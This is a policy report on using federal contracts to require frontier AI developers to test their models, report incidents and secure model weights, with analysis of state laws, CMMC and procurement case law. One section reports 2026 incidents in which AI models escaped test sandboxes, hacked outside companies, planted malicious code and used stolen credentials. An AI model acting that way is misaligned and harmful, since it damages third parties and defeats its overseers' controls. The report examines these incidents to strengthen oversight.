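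Citing a state law in the clause has two drawbacks. California's technology department must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, so they could change. The clause should therefore cite the law as it stood on a fixed date. The Trump administration also wants a single federal AI law instead of a patchwork of state rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes New York's law as in tension with that aim. Copying the state law's wording into the clause would avoid citing it and save nearly as much drafting.

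Developers could avoid more duplicate work on incident reports. All three laws allow a developer to meet the state's reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as at least as strict as its own. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois will recognise only a federal rule that also requires outside audits. The federal rule must be a law, regulation or guidance document. A clause in the FAR would probably qualify, but terms that one agency negotiated with one vendor probably would not.

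### A model clause

The contractor is often a reseller or cloud company, so the clause should set conditions on the developer of the model. A short version could read:

*The contractor may supply a frontier model only if its developer:*

1. *publishes and follows a safety framework that covers every catastrophic risk defined in SB 53;*
2. *states, for each risk, the test results that trigger safeguards, precisely enough for an outside expert to check;*
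3. *names the safeguards for each trigger, including protection of the model weights, and has them in place before release or extensive internal use;*
4. *tests before each release and after each major update, and gives CAISI the results;*
5. *names the official who may approve exceptions, and reports each exception and the reasons before it takes effect;*
6. *pays for a yearly audit by a reviewer with no financial interest in the developer;*
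7. *gives 30 days' notice of any change that weakens the framework.*

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would meet some of these terms. It set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. But it left nuclear and radiological weapons, and several behaviours related to loss of control, in a category for further research, so it would fail the second term for those risks. Its biological threshold was whether a model could meaningfully help people who have basic training create known threats. That threshold is sensible, but an outside expert could not check whether a model had crossed it without knowing which test results would count as meaningful help.

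The framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. The fifth and seventh terms would require OpenAI to tell the government before making one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026, provides for regular public risk reports and for outside review in some circumstances. These provisions partly meet the fourth and sixth terms. The policy would probably fail the third, because Anthropic dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic now presents many of its plans as public goals rather than firm commitments.

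Precise promises are also easier to enforce. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check whether a company has published a document it promised, but no one can check in the same way whether it has taken "appropriate" care.

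A developer could meet all seven terms and still miss a danger. Anthropic concluded in September that its pre-release checks had not shown how badly one of its models could behave, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. A contract can't list every test in advance, but it could require developers to update their tests after an incident.

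### Would developers promise less?

A common objection is that developers will weaken their frameworks once breaches carry penalties. State law already creates this incentive. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so developers can reduce their risk of a penalty by promising less. A federal contract would add its own penalties, including possible liability for false statements.

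OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their frameworks, but their revisions don't show that enforcement was the cause. OpenAI added its exception about rivals in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53. Anthropic dropped its promise the month after SB 53's duties began, but it mainly blamed competition, arguing that one company stopping alone would do little good. Both companies have also added commitments over the years.

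The model clause deals with this objection by setting a minimum that the developer cannot revise. Developers might still drop promises that go beyond it. To discourage that, a contract could penalise only breaches of the required terms and let developers label any further promises as goals, though they would still have to be truthful about their progress.

### What counts as an incident, and how fast to report it

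SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to, changes or steals model weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York and Illinois copied this list. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable under the first category only if it hurts someone, and by then the thief may have had the weights for months. California's legislators deliberately limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a State Assembly analysis of changes to the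 bill.

The deadlines vary more than the definitions.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
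| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness | AI Office |
| Defense Department's cyber clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | 72 hours | Discovery | Defense Department |

The EU's deadline is five days, according to the law firm BCLP. All three states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

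For a federal contract, 72 hours seems the better deadline. Defence contractors already have to report breaches of their own systems within that time, and a 2022 law on critical infrastructure sets the same limit. Fifteen days is a long time if someone has stolen a model's weights or a model has left malicious code on other companies' computers. The first report can also be short. New York requires only the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and developers can amend the report later.

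But early reports can be wrong. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, after more analysis, the company had concluded that the models behaved recklessly and disregarded evidence that their targets were real. A contract should therefore require a brief notice within 72 hours and a full report some weeks later.

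### The 2026 test incidents

OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. After OpenAI disclosed this on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins by its models. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

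In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the code, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

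None of these incidents appears to meet the state definition. Nobody has reported a death or injury, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. The deception category comes closest because OpenAI's models got around a control, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception of the developer. Anthropic found weak evidence that Mythos 5's stated reasoning did not match its internal state, but found no attempt to conceal its actions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

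The table applies each rule to the three cases that Anthropic found on July 24.

| Rule | Reportable? | Deadline if the rule had applied |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | August 8 |
| New York and Illinois | No; same definition, and not yet in force | July 27 |
| EU code | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | July 29 |
| Defense Department's cyber clause | No; the models broke into other companies' systems | July 27 |

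The EU answer is uncertain because the code may not cover a test of a model not yet on the European market. Anthropic could have met even the shortest of these deadlines. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on July 27, except for one it had not yet been able to reach, and published its account on July 30.

Pho's outlet, Mission Local, notes that SB 53 also did not cover break-ins by Meta's models or an incident in May in which AI agents hijacked a German website. Reuters did not link the German case to OpenAI until September. Without a duty to report, officials may depend on journalists to find out about such cases.

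In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the state's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A state can therefore sue a developer over an incident that SB 53 did not require the developer to report, but officials have to learn of the incident first.

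### A reporting duty that would have covered them

A federal clause could require the developer to notify CAISI and the contracting agency within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that:

- a model has gained unauthorised access to an outside system, including during a test
- someone has gained unauthorised access to model weights
- a model has deceived its developer or evaded controls, outside a test designed to provoke this
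- a model has contributed to death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure

The first item would have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models, whether or not the government had bought the model involved. The developer should also have to tell the affected organisations. The state laws send reports to officials, but the victims may not know that anything has happened. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions.

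A broader definition would produce more reports to review. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the main choices California faces. CAISI has few staff to spare, so the clause should cover actual intrusions but not every failed attempt in a test.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. A federal clause would need similar protection, because a report could reveal an unfixed flaw or a victim's identity. But complete secrecy would prevent other developers from learning from the incident. California addresses this with a yearly public summary, starting in 2027, that omits company names. CAISI could publish a similar summary.

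Even a 72-hour deadline has no effect until the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A contract could shorten this delay by requiring developers to monitor dangerous tests as they run and to check beforehand that the test environment is sealed. The duty should also cover outside testers. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

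## Can the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification be extended to protect model weights?

Congress has told the Defense Department to write security requirements for AI contractors that cover model weights, and to make them an extension of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) as far as feasible. CMMC is already legally enforceable, because a company without the required certification cannot win the contract. But it protects government information on contractors' computers, whereas weights belong to the developer and are mostly stored on systems that CMMC does not cover. The department also suspended CMMC's outside assessments in July 2026.

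### How CMMC works

CMMC covers two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is non-public material that the government provides, or a company produces for it, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive. It is information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or holds, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Technical drawings of a weapon part are a typical example.

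GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels, which depend on how sensitive the information is.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Assessment as planned | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company assesses itself every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from a NIST standard | Every three years, by an accredited outside firm if the information is defence-related and otherwise by the company | Self-assessment only |
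| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 against advanced attackers | Defense Department assessors, every three years | Suspended |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. A company can miss some level 2 requirements and still receive conditional status. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* gives the minimum score as 88, and the company must meet every heavily weighted requirement. It then has 180 days to meet the rest, according to the DoD CIO's *About CMMC* page.

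A clause in the Defense Department's purchasing rules, DFARS 252.204-7021, requires a company to hold the contract's specified cybersecurity certification level at the time of award. The officials who need the product choose the level, and the contracting officer names it in the solicitation. Subcontractors that handle the protected information also need a certification level.

### From the 2010 order to the 2026 suspension

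In November 2010 President Obama's Executive Order 13556 created a single category, CUI, to replace a jumble of agency labels. Since 2016 the Defense Department has required contractors to apply the 110 requirements to protect CUI, but many did not. The department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors applied the rules inconsistently, and a 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

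Congress ordered a consistent cybersecurity framework in the defence act for fiscal 2020, and the department created CMMC with five levels. Contractors objected to its complexity and above all to the cost of outside assessments. Many of these objections came from small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the department's suppliers. In November 2021 the department cut the five levels to three and let more companies assess themselves. The rule establishing the revised programme took effect in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2025), and the DFARS clause took effect on November 10, 2025.

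The department planned to phase in CMMC over three years, starting mostly with self-assessments. Outside assessments for level 2 were due to begin on November 10, 2026. On July 13 the department suspended them, along with the government assessments for level 3. Contracting officers had to remove both assessment requirements from open solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The 110 security requirements still apply, and the department still carries out some assessments itself.

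A task force reviewing the programme received more than 1,100 responses from industry. More than half supported the pause and some reform, according to the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). In October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-running problems (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

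### The dispute over cost and small firms

The department estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration's estimate is much higher, at up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). The estimates probably differ because the second includes preparation for the assessment. According to MeriTalk, Davies argued that these costs and a severe shortage of assessors were driving small and innovative companies out of defence work.

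Defenders of CMMC dispute the shortage of assessors. The programme had 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, published about six months before the November deadline, reported that 1.4% of companies had the certificate they needed. But Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* calculates that assessors could have handled about twice as many certifications as they issued. On this view, most companies had never met the 110 requirements and faced the cost of rules they should have followed for years. Summit 7 and Infonaligy both sell services to contractors, so they have an interest in the programme, but the history of poor compliance documented by GAO supports Summit 7's argument.

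Self-assessment is cheaper, but the survey that Schoemaker cited suggests self-assessed scores are unreliable. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that contractors doubt their own scores even though those scores are at a record high. An inaccurate score can lead to a fraud case, which gives companies some reason to be careful. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

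### What section 1513 requires

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act directs the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), explicitly covers model weights, along with source code, training data and the methods used to develop the system. The framework must address insider threats, theft, tampering and poisoned training data. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and the strictest requirements must be similar to those for national security systems.

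The department must then amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI. The duty applies to companies with a "contract or other agreement" with the department, which appears to include other transaction agreements.

Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of stronger security against any resulting slowdown in AI development and deployment. This could justify dropping a burdensome safeguard that adds little protection, but it could also justify a weak framework, because delays are easier to observe than prevented thefts. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed, as Hegseth's January strategy memo did.

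The section sets no deadline for the framework or the DFARS change. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that CMMC also began with a defence act and took years to come into effect. It took almost six years. At that pace, contractors would not have to follow the AI requirements until late 2031.

The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the department owed the defence committees a progress update. It did not have to publish the update, and neither the update nor a draft framework appears to be public. Four weeks later, the department suspended outside assessments in the programme it was supposed to extend. The suspension does not repeal section 1513, but it leaves open whether anyone other than the developer would check the security of its model weights.

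Two related provisions could help. Section 1512 requires a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI, with findings due by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon could use that guidance as the technical basis for a contract requirement.

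### Why weights fit badly into CMMC

The definition of CUI excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that did not come from an agency or from work done for one. This normally excludes a commercial model's weights, though they could become CUI if, for example, the developer retrained the model for the Pentagon on controlled documents. Section 1513 avoids the problem by naming weights directly, but the department would still have to change CMMC's scope or write a separate clause.

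Companies also use the two kinds of information differently. A contractor can usually keep controlled drawings on a few computers and give access only to the staff on that project, but a developer has to load its weights onto large clusters of chips to serve customers and give its researchers access so they can improve the model. Some of CMMC's basic controls, such as strong login checks, activity logs and encryption of stored data, are still useful for weights, but they are not designed for a file that must stay in constant use on so many machines.

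The research institute RAND designed five security levels specifically for model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack weights and defines each level by the attackers it should stop. CMMC's levels depend on the sensitivity of the data, so the comparison below is approximate.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Nearest CMMC level |
|---|---|---|
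| 1 | Amateurs | Level 1 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Level 2 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Level 3, in part |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | Level 3 is aimed at some of these attackers, but protects CUI |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

A frontier model is an obvious target for the states in the bottom two rows. RAND's recommendations include keeping copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hiring outside experts to try to steal them. CMMC requires companies to limit access and screen staff, but a researcher who needs the weights for work could pass every check and still copy them.

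Several other threats are largely outside CMMC's design:

- **Theft from a running model.** Encryption protects stored files, but ordinary systems decrypt weights in memory when the model is working. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data protected during use.
- **Copying through the product.** A customer can send a model huge numbers of questions and train an imitation on the answers. Login checks do not stop someone who has permission to use the model.
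- **Tampering.** An attacker might poison the training data or plant a hidden trigger without stealing anything. CMMC is mainly about keeping information secret.
- **Actions by the model itself.** OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in 2026. Security rules written for human users may not contain a model that can find software flaws and already runs inside the developer's network.

### One model in two places

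Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to Pentagon staff who handle controlled unclassified information (CUI). The developer runs the chatbot on a separate government cloud and uses the same weights on a commercial cluster for other customers. A level 2 assessment covers the systems that handle CUI and those that protect them. BDO advises that contractors can often build a secure enclave for CUI work and leave their commercial operations out of scope.

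| Item | Inside the CMMC boundary? | Covered by section 1513? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon staff's prompts and files | Yes, where they contain CUI | Not the main concern |
| Weights on the government cloud | Yes in practice, because they share its protected systems | Yes |
| The same weights on the commercial cluster | No | Probably, but a developer could dispute it |
| Code and data used to train the model | No | Yes, by the definition |
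| Accounts of staff who work only on the commercial copy | No | Depends on the framework |
| A stronger model that the Pentagon has not acquired | No | No |

The enclave protects documents well because they exist only on the government cloud. It protects the weights much less, since a thief can steal the less protected copy on the commercial side. If a foreign intelligence service bribed an engineer there, it would get the same model that the Pentagon uses and could search it for weaknesses without anyone noticing. The developer could still truthfully report full compliance with CMMC. It probably would not have to report the theft under the department's existing cyber clause, unless the theft also affected defence information or critical support for the military.

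Section 1513 could close this gap, but its text can be read to protect either every copy of the weights or only the government's. It covers the weights of any system the department acquires, and those weights are the same numbers wherever the developer stores them. It also bases protection on the harm that theft would do, which is the same whichever copy is stolen. However, the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from using AI, and Congress wanted the requirements "narrowly tailored". A developer could argue that both phrases limit the duty to the government's copy.

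The department could require the certification to cover every system that holds a usable copy of the acquired weights, including backups and the training cluster. A developer that wanted to keep its commercial cluster outside the certification would then have to train a different model for the government.

### What stronger protection would cost

The small-firm objection is much weaker for frontier developers. Even the Small Business Administration's figure of $593,800 is less than a hundredth of one percent of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. The larger burden would be slower work. Researchers might lose direct access to weights, wait for approval to move them, or have to use hardware with extra protections. Stopping the most capable states from stealing weights would take considerably more investment than companies were making when RAND published its security levels.

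Section 1513 also covers small companies that adapt or host AI for the department, and they could face the same problem as CMMC's small suppliers. The department could limit the burden by basing each company's requirements on the model it handles. A company hosting an open-weight model has no secret weights to steal, so it would mainly need protection against tampering. A small company hosting a frontier developer's weights would need much stronger security, or could leave the hosting to a large cloud provider.

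Any shortage of assessors would also matter less for protecting model weights, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and the department already has its own team for level 3 assessments. That team could assess these developers with help from the NSA, though it would need people who understand large AI clusters and would have to check more often than every three years. Davies criticised CMMC for relying on checks at a single point in time, and section 1513 already lists continuous monitoring among the practices the framework must cover.

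## What could the executive branch require without a new law?

A president could probably use existing law to require developers to test and secure the models that agencies buy. Conditions on a developer's other models would be much harder to defend, because appeals courts disagree about how much power the main purchasing statute gives the president. A later president could quickly cancel either kind of condition.

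Tillipman describes three routes by which taking part in federal testing could become a condition of federal sales:

- **Statute.** Congress writes the requirement into purchasing law, as it did with Section 508 on accessible technology.
- **Formal executive action.** The president issues an order, and OMB and the purchasing agencies turn it into contract terms.
- **Informal terms.** An agency gives credit for testing in a single solicitation, or a main contractor demands it from suppliers, without any government-wide rule.

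Informal contract terms are the quickest option, since a contracting officer can put them in the next solicitation. But they bind only the companies that want that contract, and anyone tracking the policy would have to read thousands of solicitations. A president who wanted one rule for every agency would need formal executive action, which has produced most of the legal disputes.

### From an executive order to a contract clause

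An executive order instructs agencies and does not itself change any company's contract. Its practical effect depends on how agencies apply it until they adopt formal rules or binding guidance, as the law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in *New Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price Contracting* (2026). A safety condition would normally go through four steps:

1. The president signs an order that states the policy, for example that agencies may buy only frontier models that CAISI has tested.
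2. OMB sends agencies a memo that defines the covered models and sets deadlines.
3. The FAR Council, the group of officials who maintain the FAR, proposes an amendment. If the president wants faster results, agencies adopt the new text through class deviations.
4. Contracting officers put the clause into new solicitations and contracts.

These steps can take only a few weeks. On March 26, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14398, which requires contractors to pledge not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to Cooley's *Executive Order Targets Federal Contractors' 'Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities'*. The order gave agencies 30 days to put a clause into contracts and subcontracts, and a FAR deviation followed in April, according to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026). Existing contracts change more slowly because,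 as Morgan Lewis notes, a new FAR clause generally applies to them only after a modification. OpenAI's agreement with GSA runs to the end of 2028, so its present terms could last two years unless GSA modifies it.

FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, shows that guidance to agencies can work as a requirement for companies for years. OMB created it in December 2011 with a memo that bound only agencies, and Congress did not write it into law until December 2022.

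Agencies accepted FedRAMP partly because it saved them work. Federal law already made them responsible for the security of their information systems, and a common baseline spared each agency from repeating the analysis. Central testing of frontier models could appeal to agencies for the same reason. But no comparable statute requires every agency to check a model for dangerous capabilities, so an agency in a hurry could more easily skip the test. FedRAMP also had a public baseline, whereas the June 2026 order on frontier models relies on a classified one.

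### How far the president's purchasing power extends

Presidents usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act, to impose conditions on contractors. It lets the president set policies the president "considers necessary to carry out" the act, whose stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of purchasing. Presidents cite it for defence contracts too, because the statute behind much defence purchasing has no similar wording, according to The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022).

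The broadest reading comes from the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had set voluntary limits on wage and price increases to fight inflation, then required companies to certify that they followed them to receive contracts above $5 million. The court upheld the order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus", or connection, between the limits and economy and efficiency. It read "economy" and "efficiency" to include the price, quality, suitability and availability of what the government buys.

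Carter's limits applied to a company's whole business, so *Kahn* gives some support to company-level safety conditions. But the savings in that case were easy to trace, since contractors that raised prices less would charge the government less. The court stressed this link between the limits and the savings, and warned that it was not writing the president a "blank check".

In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996) because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act. A president therefore cannot use contracts to override another statute, even if the condition might make purchasing more efficient. This limit matters less for AI at present, because no federal statute appears to give developers a right to sell models without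 safety tests. Congress could create a conflict, for example by passing the House provision that limits contract clauses in purchases of commercial products.

Courts became more sceptical after President Biden required contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. In 2022 the Sixth Circuit held that the act's statement of purpose gives the president no power by itself, so a president must carry out one of the act's operative provisions, which tell agencies what they may or must do. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits also ruled against the mandate that year. The Fifth Circuit warned that a looser reading would let a president make contractors certify that their employees took daily vitamins. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in *Kristin Mayes v. Joseph Biden* in 2023, but vacated that decision after Biden rescinded the order.

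Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers divided the courts again. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in 2024 for companies with permits to offer recreation on federal land. In *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected it, finding that no operative provision supported it. The court added that the wage failed even the looser test, because the Labor Department expected it to cost contractors $1.7 billion a year and had not quantified any savings. Judge Sanchez dissented, arguing that agencies may set the terms of their contracts and the president may direct how they do so. The Fifth Circuit then upheld the wage in *State of Texas v. Trump* (2025), with reasoning similar to the Tenth Circuit's, but later vacated that decision too.

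| Test | Appeals courts | What the president must show |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to economy and efficiency | D.C., Fourth and Tenth Circuits | A reasonable link between the condition and better or cheaper purchasing |
| Operative provision | Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | A specific section of the act that the condition carries out |
| Unsettled | Fifth Circuit | Its 2022 ruling went against the vaccine mandate; its 2025 wage ruling no longer stands |

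The first test is lenient. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* concluded that even an "attenuated link" might satisfy it. But planning for the stricter test is safer, because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where several frontier developers are based and could sue. Anthropic sued over its exclusion from federal business in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

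The Ninth Circuit also said that the general purpose of the Defense Production Act surely does not let a president impose whatever industrial regulation seems good for national security. ARI's plan relies on a more specific power in Title VII of the act to obtain information from industry, so it has a stronger basis for requiring reports than for requiring approval before release.

### Which safety conditions are safest?

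The most useful operative provision for a safety condition is 41 U.S.C. 3306, which lets an agency specify its needs and impose restrictive conditions, but only as far as those needs require or another law authorises. The table rates four possible conditions on both tests. The ratings are judgments, since none of these cases concerned AI.

| Condition | Connection test | Operative-provision test | Legal risk |
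|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model being sold | Strong | Strong | Lowest |
| Secure the weights of the model being sold | Strong | Strong for sensitive uses | Low |
| Publish a safety framework | Plausible | Weak unless the framework helps the buyer | Moderate |
| Test all of a developer's models | Possible with good evidence of savings | Probably fails | Highest |

**Testing the model being sold** is the easiest requirement to defend because it concerns the product's quality and suitability. An agency that connects a model to its network needs to know whether the model might break into other systems or evade its safeguards. It is less obvious that the agency needs to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, since that danger falls mainly on the public. The government could argue that it would pay much of the cost of responding to an attack, but that is further from an ordinary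 buyer's concerns.

Requiring **weight security** is nearly as safe legally, and the requirement can cover more of the developer's business while staying connected to the purchase. The commercial copy is the same model the agency buys, so the agency has a reason to want every copy protected. Section 1513 gives the Defense Department an additional basis for the requirement. Neither argument covers the weights of a model the government has not bought.

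**A published framework** is harder to justify because an agency can learn what it needs from a private copy. The best argument for publication is probably that outside experts and other agencies could check the document, which would save each buyer some work. Publication would also add little work for the largest developers, since California already requires them to publish frameworks. An agency could more easily defend requiring a developer to follow its framework when developing the model being sold than in all its work.

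**Testing all of a developer's models** is the legally riskiest requirement. A president could argue that attackers will use untested models against federal networks, so testing them would reduce the government's security costs. This resembles the argument in *Kahn* that lower inflation across the economy would save the government money. But in *Kahn* the D.C. Circuit could point to lower contract prices, whereas here the savings would mostly come from attacks that never happened. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the agency would also have to explain why buying one chatbot required testing a model it would never use.

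Before imposing any of the four conditions, officials should estimate its costs and benefits. They should also consider alternatives, because the Ninth Circuit held that the Labor Department had acted arbitrarily by failing to consider any alternative to the $15 wage. For testing, one alternative might be to require only a short test for minor updates.

The wording of the contract clause matters too, because many developers sell through cloud companies and resellers. The Ninth Circuit held that Biden's wage order also exceeded the president's authority by covering subcontractors. A clause that required the contractor to supply only tested models might be legally safer than one that imposed duties directly on a subcontractor, because it would describe the product the agency wanted.

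### Competition, public comment and certifications

A condition that fits the Procurement Act must also comply with the laws on how agencies buy. Under section 3306, a solicitation with restrictive conditions must "permit full and open competition". A rule that only models tested by CAISI may compete could be open to legal challenge if CAISI had a three-month queue or refused to test small developers' models. Those companies could argue that the government had excluded them because it lacked staff, not because their models were unsafe. Making models provisionally eligible while they wait for testing would reduce the legal risk as well as the delay.

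An executive order does not excuse an agency from these rules. In 2025 the IRS awarded a contract without competition for scanning tax filings, citing the deadline in an order on digital payments. The Court of Federal Claims rejected that justification, according to Pillsbury's *Executive Orders Don’t Trump the FAR*.

An evaluation factor carries less risk than an eligibility requirement because untested models can still compete. It also has its own statutory basis in 41 U.S.C. 3703, which has agencies choose the most advantageous offer by considering price and the other factors in the solicitation. The Ninth Circuit said this section could not support a nationwide wage rule because it covers only how agencies compare bids, but an evaluation factor is part of that comparison.

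Public comment requirements can delay a government-wide clause. Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, a purchasing rule with a significant cost or administrative impact on contractors normally cannot take effect until 60 days after the government publishes it for comment. Officials can waive this in urgent and compelling circumstances, but the rule is then temporary and they must still invite comments. Agencies use class deviations, as GSA did for its AI clause, to act before formal rulemaking. A developer could argue that a costly deviation is in effect a new rule and needs public comment, so it would be sensible to publish a draft and answer comments.

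Under 41 U.S.C. 1304, the FAR cannot require a new certification unless a statute specifically requires it or the administrator for federal procurement policy approves a written justification. For an agency's own regulations, the agency head gives that approval. This is a weak limit on a determined president, because these officials work for the president. An agency could also avoid the need for approval by making developers follow their frameworks without signing a separate statement, though that would give up some of a certification's legal force.

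Another weakness is that CAISI, as Tillipman notes, lacks the statutory backing it needs. An agency can still make a CAISI test a term of its contracts, because the developer agrees to the test in return for federal business. But no statute guarantees that CAISI will exist, accept every developer's model or finish on time. A clause requiring the test should therefore name an alternative tester, so that vendors can still comply if the administration reorganises CAISI.

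### Free speech and the anti-DEI clause

The First Amendment also limits what the government can demand in return for money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a legal requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide which activities to fund, but it may not use the funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme.

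The case was about grants, but contractors have free-speech rights too. Requirements to test models and secure their weights mostly regulate conduct, so they should raise few free-speech problems. A framework requirement is easier to challenge because the developer has to write and publish the framework, which may cover models that the government does not buy. The government could reduce the risk by asking for facts, such as which tests the developer runs, and not making the developer endorse an official view of how dangerous AI is. In *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, Hughes (2025) expected the order on "woke AI" to raise First Amendment questions. That order is harder to defend than a required test of hacking skill because it concerns the viewpoints a model expresses.

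The closest current test is the litigation over President Trump's January 2025 order, which made contractors and grant recipients certify that they did not run illegal diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. A federal judge in Maryland blocked the certification requirement the next month, but the Fourth Circuit suspended that injunction in March 2025 and vacated it on February 6, 2026. The appeals court reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to run programmes that violate anti-discrimination law, according to JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against DEI Executive Orders*. Contractors can still sue if the government terminates a particular contract in violation of their free-speech rights.

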